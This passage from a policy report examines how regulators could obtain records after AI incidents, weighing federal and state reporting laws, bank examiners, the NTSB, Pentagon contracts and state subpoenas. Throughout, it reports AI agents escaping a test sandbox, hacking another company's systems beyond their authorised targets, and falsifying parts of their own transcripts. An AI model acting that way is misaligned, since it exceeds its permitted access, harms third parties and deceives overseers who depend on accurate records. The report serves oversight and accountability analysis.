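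Congress also exempted CIRCIA reporting from the Paperwork Reduction Act's approval process, so CISA does not need the approval that Commerce might need to survey five developers.

### What CISA can do about a missing report

If CISA suspects, from news reports or other information the government holds, that a covered entity failed to report an incident, the Director may ask the company for information. If the company does not answer adequately within 72 hours, the Director may issue a subpoena but may not delegate that power. If the company ignores the subpoena, the Director can refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can sue in a federal district court. The court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

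| Step | Hours | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company reasonably believes an incident has occurred and does not report it | 72, set by statute | 72 |
| CISA requests information and gets no adequate answer | 72, set by statute | 144 |
| CISA issues a subpoena and waits for its deadline | 72, assumed; the statute sets no figure | 216 |
| The Attorney General sues and a court orders compliance | 168–672, assumed | 384–888 |

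CISA therefore cannot issue a compulsory demand until a company has stayed silent for 144 hours, or six days. A court case brings the total to between 16 and 37 days. The statute sets no upper limit. The table assumes that CISA sends its request as soon as the reporting deadline passes, but in practice CISA would first have to find out about the unreported incident.

The subpoena is also narrower than one under section 705. CISA can use it to establish whether a covered incident occurred, to obtain the information the report should have contained, and to assess the effects on national security, the economy or public health. Those purposes might justify demanding some logs, but they seem unlikely to justify demanding weights or training records.

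Companies have a good reason to answer the first request. Federal, state and local governments generally may not regulate a company based on what it told CISA in a report or in reply to that request. If the company waits for the subpoena, the Director may pass its answers to the Attorney General or a regulator, who can use them for enforcement or prosecution. CIRCIA sets no fine for failing to report, but *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024) includes a section on referring companies to the Homeland Security official who handles suspension and debarment from government contracts. A developer that sells to federal agencies might worry more about such a referral than about contempt.

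### The final rule was still under review in early December 2026

Companies do not have to report incidents under CIRCIA until the dates that CISA sets in its final rule. CISA missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for the rule, held more public meetings in June 2026 and then aimed for September. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The review was still pending on 10 November, and there was no sign of publication by early December. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

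The review can take up to 90 days, until 30 December. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a note from the law firm Wiley, points out that the White House has cleared many final rules in a few weeks. After publication, Congress normally gets at least 60 days to consider a major rule before it takes effect, and this one is almost certainly major. If the review takes the full 90 days, the duty is unlikely to start before March 2027, and CISA could choose a later date.

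The text of the final rule is not public, so anything said about its scope rests on the 2024 proposal.

### A law written for victims

A frontier developer would probably be a covered entity under that proposal. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, and none of the leading developers is a small business. But many participants in the June meetings asked CISA to drop the size test. If CISA does, coverage would depend on the criteria for each sector, which in the 2024 proposal included supplying information technology to the federal government. Most leading American developers supply the government, but a developer without federal customers might fall outside the rule.

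The larger difficulty is that the duty applies to an entity that "experiences" an incident, which most naturally means the victim. The required contents of the report also fit that reading, since they include the effect on the company's own operations and whatever it knows about who was responsible. OpenAI's agents carried out the July intrusion at Hugging Face. On that reading, CIRCIA would have required Hugging Face to report the intrusion, if the company was large enough to be covered, but would not have required OpenAI to report it.

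Hugging Face had detected the intruder by 13 July, so its report would have been due by 16 July, the day it told the public. The report could not have named OpenAI, but it would have given CISA technical traces of the attack to circulate. The statute requires CISA to review each report immediately and to share anonymised warning signs quickly where they relate to a continuing threat.

OpenAI's own systems were affected, though. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models exploited an unknown flaw in an internal service and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. An outside hacker who did that would very likely have caused a covered incident. Because OpenAI had asked its models to hack, it could invoke an exception for incidents caused in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner.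 But it had asked them to hack test targets, and nobody had requested an attack on the server that supplied software packages. CISA would have the better argument, though a company could reasonably dispute it.

If CISA's reading is right, this is the most valuable report CIRCIA could have produced in July. Counting from when OpenAI opened its security incident, at 19:50 on 5 July, the report would have been due at 19:50 on 8 July, almost 20 hours after the agents reached the internet but more than two days before they began to compromise Hugging Face's production systems. CISA would still have had to recognise the report's significance, because a report of a compromised software server does not look like the start of an attack on another company.

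If OpenAI had not reported the incident and CISA had first learned of it from the public notice of 21 July, CISA could have issued a subpoena on 24 July. With a 72-hour deadline, it could have received answers on 27 July, nineteen days after the agents reached the internet.

### California's SB 53

California wrote its law for AI developers, so it does not depend on anyone being a victim. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

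- unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

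A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

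Nobody died or was injured in the July incident, and no one has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said at a state hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson later told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

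The deception clause in SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking. METR's finding that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts came out on 26 August, more than two weeks after Snow testified. Someone could argue that the agents were deceiving OpenAI to subvert its monitoring. But the clause also requires that the deception demonstrate a materially higher risk of 50 deaths, and a regulator would struggle to show that, because the falsified entries were minor. Cal OES was probably right, but the case was closer than its answer suggested.

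There is no public evidence that OpenAI filed a report under SB 53. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. The spokesperson did not say that this included a filing with Cal OES. Reports are exempt from California's public records law, so OpenAI could have filed one voluntarily without the public knowing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

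Even if the duty had applied, it would have made little difference to the timing. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so the 15-day deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public.

Lawmakers chose to narrow the law. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The state attorney general can seek that penalty for each violation, but only from the largest developers, according to the law firm O'Melveny. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

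### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply in July. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must register by 1 January. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

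New York sets a shorter deadline but uses much the same definition as California. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) gives the threshold for catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts if it causes death or bodily injury. New York would therefore probably not have received a report about Hugging Face either.

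The version New York's legislature passed in 2025 was wider. It covered events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, such as a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested or a critical failure of technical controls. Agents that break out of a test environment and attack another company fit those examples well, although lawyers could argue about how much the July incident increased the risk of mass casualties. Amendments in 2026 replaced that definition before it took effect. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had similar wording. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local he believes it would have covered the incident.

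| | CIRCIA | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Not until the dates in the final rule | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Sanction for not reporting | Subpoena, then contempt | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
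| Would OpenAI have had to report the July incident? | Arguably, for the compromise of its own systems | No, according to Cal OES | Probably not |

A third state law, in Illinois, takes effect in 2027. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

The state definitions would also have excluded most of the other known incidents. An Anthropic manager told the August hearing that the company's three cases happened because someone had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). The models got into real organisations' systems while operating as if they were still in an exercise. Mission Local also reports that agents hijacked a German website in May, an incident Reuters linked to OpenAI.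 SB 53 covered none of these. An authority would most like to know about near misses of this kind, because the next one might be worse.

### Why a report rarely includes logs

A California report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more but does not have to, whereas CIRCIA requires supplements. SB 53's section on incident reports requires Cal OES to review them but gives it no power to demand the underlying records.

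CIRCIA reports are more detailed, covering the affected systems, the dates, the vulnerabilities and methods the intruder used, the defences in place and the kinds of data the intruder took. Companies supply this information through a web form, and only "to the extent applicable and available". In its current voluntary form, updated on 9 November, CISA asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider threat. If a developer's own agent had attacked its servers, the developer might be unsure whether to report hacking or an insider threat.

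Neither report has to include activity logs, with good reason. After three days, a company often does not know which logs matter. An agency that received the July transcripts without an explanation would have needed weeks to read them. Logs also contain passwords, customer data and details of unrepaired flaws. According to Fein and colleagues, some participants in CISA's meetings worried that even the proposed reports would collect too much of this information in one place. A government database of complete logs would be a much better target for hackers.

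Still, a one-page report cannot cover most of what an investigator first needs to know. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, says that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One easy improvement would be to require the report to list which logs exist, where they are and when the company would normally delete them. An authority with that list could write a precise demand the same day.

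According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the largest developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. An official who had read OpenAI's summary might have known in July that the company was running a powerful unreleased model. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether they mention such models.

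### Are 72 hours too few?

British and EU law also set 72-hour deadlines, and American banks have only 36 hours to notify their regulators of serious computer incidents. The main argument for fast reporting is that other people may be at risk. The flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited was in software that other companies might also have been running, and the stolen credentials could have given access to other systems. An early report also lets an authority send a preservation request before records expire or responders rebuild the machines.

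Companies object that after three days they know little and may be wrong. The objection has some merit, since a report on July 23 could have repeated OpenAI's mistaken belief that it had shut down every copy of the models involved. The people who have to write the report are also often trying to contain the incident, and they may have to write several reports. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, speakers at a panel of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, described how a single incident at a utility can require reports to several agencies with different deadlines and definitions.

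To address concerns about accuracy, CISA says companies can report what they know and correct it in a supplement. That is reasonable if officials treat the first report as provisional. To avoid duplication, companies need not report to CISA if they already have to give another federal agency similar information within a similar time and the two agencies have agreed to share it. The 2024 proposal named no existing rule that qualified. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements. A report to California or New York would not exempt a company from reporting to CISA, because the statute's exception mentions only federal agencies.

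Participants in CISA's meetings also warned that broad definitions would bury the agency in trivial reports. This objection is stronger for AI developers than the one about accuracy. In testing, agents fairly often probe places they should not, and a duty to report every case would produce many reports that nobody reads. A threshold of death or $1 billion in damage avoids that problem, but the authority would receive almost no reports. A duty to report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a system outside the developer's control, or takes administrator control of one inside it, would have covered the July incident without covering every failed attempt.

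On those terms, responders need not spend long on a first notice due within 72 hours. They could name the system, say whether it was still running, confirm that the company had stopped deleting records and give a telephone number. They could send the longer account in two weeks.

The length of a reporting deadline matters less when a company is slow to notice an incident. Anthropic did not discover the Claude intrusion of January 2026 until August, and an authority would have learned of it 12 days earlier under a 72-hour deadline than under a 15-day one.

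## Regulators and customers with a standing right to look inside a company

Officials with the power to examine a company do not have to wait for it to notice and report an incident. They usually already know which systems the company runs, where it keeps its logs and whom to call.

A standing right to look inside a company saves time mainly on issuing the demand and arguing about it. Officials starting a section 705 survey would need between 16 hours and four and a half days just to serve their demands. An examiner who already works with the company could ask for the same records in the morning and perhaps start reading them that afternoon. Companies also have less reason to refuse, because they will need the same regulator's approval on other matters later.

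No federal agency has a standing right to inspect frontier AI developers as such. Several agencies have that right over industries that buy from developers, and bank regulators can sometimes also examine the work a developer does for a bank.

### Bank examiners and the companies that banks hire

Three federal agencies examine American banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The law requires a full on-site examination at least once a year, or every 18 months for small, healthy banks. The agencies assign teams to the largest banks all year. Examiners can read a bank's records and question its staff under oath. A bank that obstructs them risks fines and the removal of its executives, so banks very rarely refuse outright.

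Banks have long hired other companies to do their computing. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, regulators can examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank, including computing, as fully as if the bank performed them on its own premises (*Regulation and examination of bank service companies*, U.S. Code). The bank must also tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days, so the regulator should know who the suppliers are before anything goes wrong.

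Examiners have used this power on very large technology companies, though sometimes with restricted access. In April 2019, staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond visited an Amazon site in Virginia to look at the company's cloud business. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon employees escorted them, let them read certain documents on Amazon laptops and did not let them take anything away. Such restrictions would make it hard to examine a thousand agent transcripts.

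Expertise is also limited. Open Banker estimates that about 600 of some 10,000 federal bank examiners specialise in information technology. These specialists have their own career track and examination procedures, and they know how to check backups and access controls, but few of them are likely to have much experience with the records of AI agents.

Since May 2022 banks have also had to notify their regulator of a serious computer incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. An incident counts if it has caused, or is reasonably likely to cause, material disruption to the bank's operations, a major line of business or the stability of the financial system. An email or a telephone call is enough, because the examiner can inspect the bank for further details.

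Suppliers have a looser duty to tell the affected bank as soon as possible once they determine that an incident has materially disrupted their service for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to. This threshold suits power cuts and ransomware better than AI agents, because an agent can do a lot of harm without interrupting the service.

### An agent that posts refunds to the wrong accounts

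Suppose a large national bank uses a developer's model, running on the developer's computers, as an agent that sorts disputed card payments and posts refunds. At 09:00 on a Monday the agent starts sending refunds to the wrong accounts. At 15:00 the bank decides the problem is serious enough to report, which gives it until 03:00 on Wednesday to notify the OCC. The examiners assigned to the bank might well hear about it on Monday afternoon and could ask for the bank's own logs at once.

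| Record | Could the examiner reach it? |
| --- | --- |
| The bank's copies of the agent's inputs, outputs and actions | Yes, by examining the bank |
| The contract, and any security reviews the developer gave the bank | Yes, by examining the bank |
| The developer's activity logs for the bank's account | Yes, if the developer still has them |
| The model version, standing instructions and safeguards used for the bank | Probably, as part of the service |
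| Security incidents on machines that serve the bank | Probably |
| Weights and training records | Doubtful; the examiner would have to show that the service cannot be examined without them |
| Logs of the developer's other customers | No, unless those customers are also banks |
| Transcripts of internal tests and unreleased models | No, unless they ran on systems that also serve the bank |

The examiner would get the bank's records within hours and, if the developer cooperates, the developer's within days. The Act applies to a list of services that includes posting deposits, bookkeeping, statistics and similar functions. An agent that posts refunds fits that list well, but a coding assistant for the bank's programmers fits less well, and its developer could refuse the examiner on that ground.

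The means of enforcement are also uncertain. According to PolicyRisk's *Regulation and Examination of Bank Service Companies* (2026), the agencies can issue the rules and orders they need to enforce the Act, and a bank service company has to follow the main banking enforcement statute as if it were an insured bank. But a bank service company here means one that banks own, so a developer that banks merely hire could argue that the enforcement statute does not apply to it. The regulator would then probably press the bank, which could use its contract to press the developer. Congressional Research Service's *Technology Service Providers for Banks* (2019) describes regulators' guidance that banks should oversee their vendors continuously, so a bank that had not negotiated access to the logs would have to explain why.

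If the bank had chosen to have the developer store nothing, only the bank's copies would exist. If a credit union had bought the same agent, its federal regulator could not have examined the developer, because Congress let that regulator's power over vendors expire in 2001. The EU and the UK let financial authorities oversee critical technology suppliers directly.

A contract with a bank would not have entitled an examiner to the July transcripts, because they came from OpenAI's own evaluations. An examiner would have had a better argument for getting information about the machines that agents took over on 19 July, but only if those machines or the passwords on them were also used to serve banks.

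A company that gives a banking agency a legally privileged document during supervision keeps the privilege against everyone else. This rule would be worth copying for AI incidents. Lawyers often withhold documents because they fear that private litigants will get them next, and the rule removes much of that concern.

### Cars, reactors and aircraft

Since 2021, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Companies originally had one day to report a serious crash and had to send an update after ten days. In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed this to a single five-day deadline, with monthly reports for many minor crashes.

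If NHTSA wants more information, it can send a special order, a list of questions that the company must answer, under oath if NHTSA requires it. In July 2023 it sent Tesla a special order about a setting that let drivers take their hands off the wheel for longer without a warning, and gave the company about a month to respond. A company that refuses to answer can be fined around $28,000 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA can also inspect premises and hold a crashed vehicle for up to 72 hours.

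Nuclear power has much shorter deadlines. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's long-standing rules, an operator must notify the commission within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of less serious events. Cyberattacks that affect safety systems also have a one-hour deadline. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to overhaul its regulations, so the exact periods may change. The commission also stations inspectors at every operating plant, where they can move around as freely as regular employees. They can check a telephoned report by walking to the control room, which is probably more useful than a shorter deadline.

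The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but has no regulatory role. After an accident, an aircraft operator must notify the board immediately and preserve the wreckage, recorders and records until the board takes custody of them or releases them. The board reads the recorders in its own laboratory, and it can also enter property, copy records and issue subpoenas.

Manufacturers and airlines usually join an investigation as parties. They supply engineers who understand the equipment but may not send lawyers or insurers, and they may not publish information from the investigation without the board's consent. Nobody may use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it easier for parties to be frank. One objection to this system is that the company most likely to be at fault takes part in the inquiry.

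The board's experience with Tesla shows the value and limits of this system. In April 2018 the board removed Tesla as a party because the company had published information about a fatal crash in California. But when the board investigated a fatal crash in Florida two years earlier, it had needed Tesla's software to make the car's data readable. Investigators of an AI incident would depend on developers in the same way until developers agree on a common format for activity logs.

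Evidence can also leak after investigators have secured it. Federal law bars the NTSB from publishing cockpit recordings, but the board had released images of the sound spectrum of the recording from the crash of UPS Flight 2976. According to OECD's *AI Reconstructs and Leaks Protected Cockpit Audio from UPS Crash* (2026), people used AI tools to turn those images back into audio and posted it online, and the board suspended public access to its investigation files. Developers similarly worry that if they publish their models' written reasoning, competitors might learn how they trained the models. OpenAI allowed METR to print only thirty verbatim extracts from such reasoning and to paraphrase the rest.

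### The Cruise robotaxi video

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the victim into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck the victim and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the victim about 20 feet. Its cameras recorded this, and senior Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning.

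On 3 October Cruise briefed NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles and other officials by video call. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its conduct, later found that employees had meant to rely on the video of the incident to show what happened. A poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody at Cruise told them about the dragging. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA and its ten-day update also omitted the dragging.

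The Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another agency and asked for the footage. It received the full video on 13 October, eleven days after the crash, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, did not get the video until 19 October.

In 2024 Cruise paid $112,500 to the utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report meant to influence a federal investigation. The total, about $2.1 million, was small for a company of Cruise's size. Losing its permits did far more damage. The chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

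Cruise met the one-day deadline and its regulators had ample powers to demand the footage, but the regulators lost up to two and a half weeks because officials had watched a video, or part of one, without obtaining a copy. An official who accepts an AI developer's presentation of selected transcripts is in an even weaker position. Anyone who watches the whole Cruise video can see the dragging, but an agent's transcript may run to millions of words, and an omission would be very hard to spot. It is safer to ask on the first day for a complete copy and a list of everything else that exists.

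### The Pentagon as a customer

A customer can make access a term of its contract. The Pentagon's standard cybersecurity clause, usually called DFARS 7012, requires a contractor to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. The contractor must also preserve images of every system it knows was affected, and relevant monitoring data, for at least 90 days after the report. If the Pentagon asks, the contractor must provide any further information or equipment needed for a forensic analysis.

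The duty to preserve disk images, which are complete copies of a machine's storage, is the most useful part of the clause for AI incidents. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July for the internal server that its agents compromised. If the clause had applied to that server, OpenAI would have had to report the incident by 8 July and keep the images until at least 6 October. It would therefore have had to preserve a copy of the agents' first message board, which the rebuild of 6 July may have destroyed.

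The clause probably did not apply. It covers systems that hold sensitive but unclassified defence information, and incidents that affect a contractor's ability to provide critical support. A research cluster used to test unreleased models would normally fall outside it. The Pentagon also leaves the clause out of contracts that are solely for off-the-shelf products, and a developer might argue that its ordinary commercial model is such a product.

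A falling-out with the company, a real possibility given the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, would weaken the clause without cancelling it. The company would still owe a report and preserved images for an incident that happened during the contract. But the Pentagon's usual remedies are to withhold payment, end the contract or bar the company from future ones, and these have little effect once the two sides have stopped doing business. Liability for false claims against the government would still deter the company from lying. The Pentagon could also sue for access, but a court case would take far longer than the 90 days for which the company must keep the images. The clause does not cover incidents that begin after the contract ends.

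### Testing agreements with CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. It announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes this arrangement as voluntary. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

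Under the newer agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers may also supply versions with reduced safeguards, or none, for national security tests. Such tests are closer to the conditions of the July evaluations than anything a customer sees. Public descriptions of the agreements cover testing and research but do not mention a right to incident logs.

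METR reports that most of the agents in the July incident ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production. An agreement to test models before release can easily miss such a model, even when it is the company's most capable.

In a dispute, a developer could stop cooperating, and CAISI has no power to fine anyone or issue a subpoena. The government could also lose interest, as it nearly did when it reorganised the centre in 2025. Even then, the agreements would have left CAISI with staff who know the developers' technical people and have handled their models. These staff work in the Commerce Department, which runs section 705 surveys, so Commerce could have them draft the questions for a compulsory demand if a developer withdrew during an incident.

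### What METR asked for and what it got

METR published a proposal on 28 July 2026 for how independent researchers could investigate incidents in which AI agents act against people's intentions. The researchers would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They would then look for the cause in training and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower initial investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

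The next day METR agreed on terms with OpenAI for its own investigation, so readers can compare the proposal with what a developer was willing to grant.

| METR's proposal | What OpenAI provided |
| --- | --- |
| Run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts | About 285 selected ones at first, then a wider set of 1,196 on the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
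| Searches of the training data, to see how the behaviour arose | Outside the agreed scope |
| Judge the developer's planned remedies | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI invited METR for two days, then extended this to six days over three visits. METR had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. It received the wider set of transcripts during the visit of 15 and 16 August, more than three weeks after OpenAI's public notice. An investigator with legal powers could have asked for them on the first day.

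OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions. It stands by its findings, which are unflattering to OpenAI, but readers have to take METR's word that the arrangement did not soften them. That would be less of a problem if the investigators did not need the company's permission to come back.

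A legal power would not have solved METR's other difficulty, the amount of material. Its team of three used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI to have AI agents read the transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR found that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. A public investigator would need its own budget and preferably a model from a different developer.

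Developers can reasonably object that outside investigators are a security risk. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes no sensitive information was exposed. Working on the developer's premises, as in July and August, reduces this risk but gives the developer control over what investigators can see.

### Proposals for a federal investigator

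In September 2026 Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal body modelled on the NTSB. They said that, as far as they knew, nobody outside OpenAI had examined the July incident without the company's consent. The body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in experts such as METR. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026), they would protect developers by having investigations start only after defined triggers and cover only the incident itself, keeping some information confidential, and giving one agency priority over the others.

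The triggers for an investigation would need to be chosen carefully. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents at four developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A board that had to investigate every such case would soon fall behind. Unauthorised access to someone else's systems would be a workable trigger, as it would for incident reports.

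DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that members of both parties proposed such a board in November. Its value would depend heavily on whether it could compel evidence. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022, had no power to do so, and the department removed all its members in January 2025. The board nevertheless produced a severe report on the 2023 theft of American officials' email from Microsoft's systems. Microsoft cooperated with the review, which took almost eight months, but the board could not establish how the hackers had obtained a crucial signing key. Microsoft no longer had logs that might have settled the question, and a subpoena could not have recovered them.

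The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would come closer to standing access. It would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), and the Commerce Department would accredit the auditors (Reuters, 2026). *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the bill, says these private auditors would monitor risk continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year.

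A verifier already at work inside OpenAI might have seen the alert of 27 June or the compromised server of 5 July. But with reports due only twice a year, the government might not have learned of it for months, so the bill would be much more useful if it required verifiers to report serious incidents immediately. Supporters argue for private verifiers because reliable safety tests do not exist yet and small specialist groups are doing the best work on them. The usual worry about private auditors is that they come to depend on the companies they audit. The bill would also override state laws including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which would be a substantial loss if Congress weakened the federal duties before passing them.

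Two other proposals would mostly improve reporting. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell Commerce about certain dangerous incidents, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS. The July incident would probably have qualified. The SAFE AI Act, which three members outlined in November, would require developers to set up channels for working with the government and outside researchers on safety, which is considerably less than a right to inspect.

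None of these is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Meanwhile, members of Congress have been asking for information themselves. IAPP reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and asked for answers by 1 October. That deadline was ten weeks after OpenAI's public notice. A senator's letter has no legal force unless a committee follows it with a subpoena.

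At a House hearing on 2 December, Democrats promised investigations and new rules, while Republicans doubted that new laws were needed. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that Representative Eric Burlison wanted to know first where existing laws fall short, and warned that a regulation that takes two or three years to develop may not fit the technology by then. His warning is a good argument against detailed technical standards, but a weaker one against a power to obtain records, because that power does not need to specify what the records will look like.

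Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, told the same hearing that agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission should use their existing powers more. The commission can order companies to answer written questions without suspecting them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it used that power to ask five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about their AI partnerships, and gave them 45 days to reply.

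## Subpoenas from state attorneys general, company objections and court enforcement

State attorneys general, not federal agencies, appear to have made the first compulsory demands on OpenAI over the July incident. Attorneys general enforce their states' consumer-protection laws, and most can issue administrative subpoenas to investigate possible violations, so they did not need a new AI law. Even so, they took 13 days to ask OpenAI to keep its records and 30 days to order it to produce any.

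| Date (2026) | Day | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 July | 0 | OpenAI publishes its first account of the incident |
| 3 August | 13 | Fifteen attorneys general ask OpenAI to preserve records |
| 20 August | 30 | Alabama signs and posts a subpoena, which it announces on 24 August (day 34) |
| 14 September | 55 | Alabama's deadline for OpenAI's response |
| 30 September | 71 | California serves a subpoena |
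| 16 November | 118 | California sues OpenAI |

### A letter with no questions in it

On 3 August, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and 14 other attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking the company to preserve 11 categories of material (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). These included everything about the intrusion, the unreleased model, any internal investigation, earlier intrusions by OpenAI's agents, and the staff who knew about any of this. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) presented the letter as a demand for transparency, but the attorneys general did not ask OpenAI to give them any information.

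The letter asked OpenAI to preserve records and carried no penalty of its own. It mattered because a party that expects a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence. If OpenAI had deleted records after 3 August, the states could later have asked a court for sanctions. In serious cases, a judge may tell jurors to assume that the lost material would have hurt the party that destroyed it. OpenAI's duty had probably begun by 21 July anyway, since a company that announces its agents have hacked another company can expect to be sued, but the letter made it harder to dispute when the duty began.

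Under a 30-day deletion schedule, a company that stopped deleting on 3 August would have saved its records from 4 July onwards. Those records would have covered the compromised server of 5 July, by one day, but not the alert of 27 June. OpenAI had in fact kept older records. The letter went only to OpenAI, so it did not protect the logs of the third party whose machines the agents had used as a base.

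### What Alabama asked for

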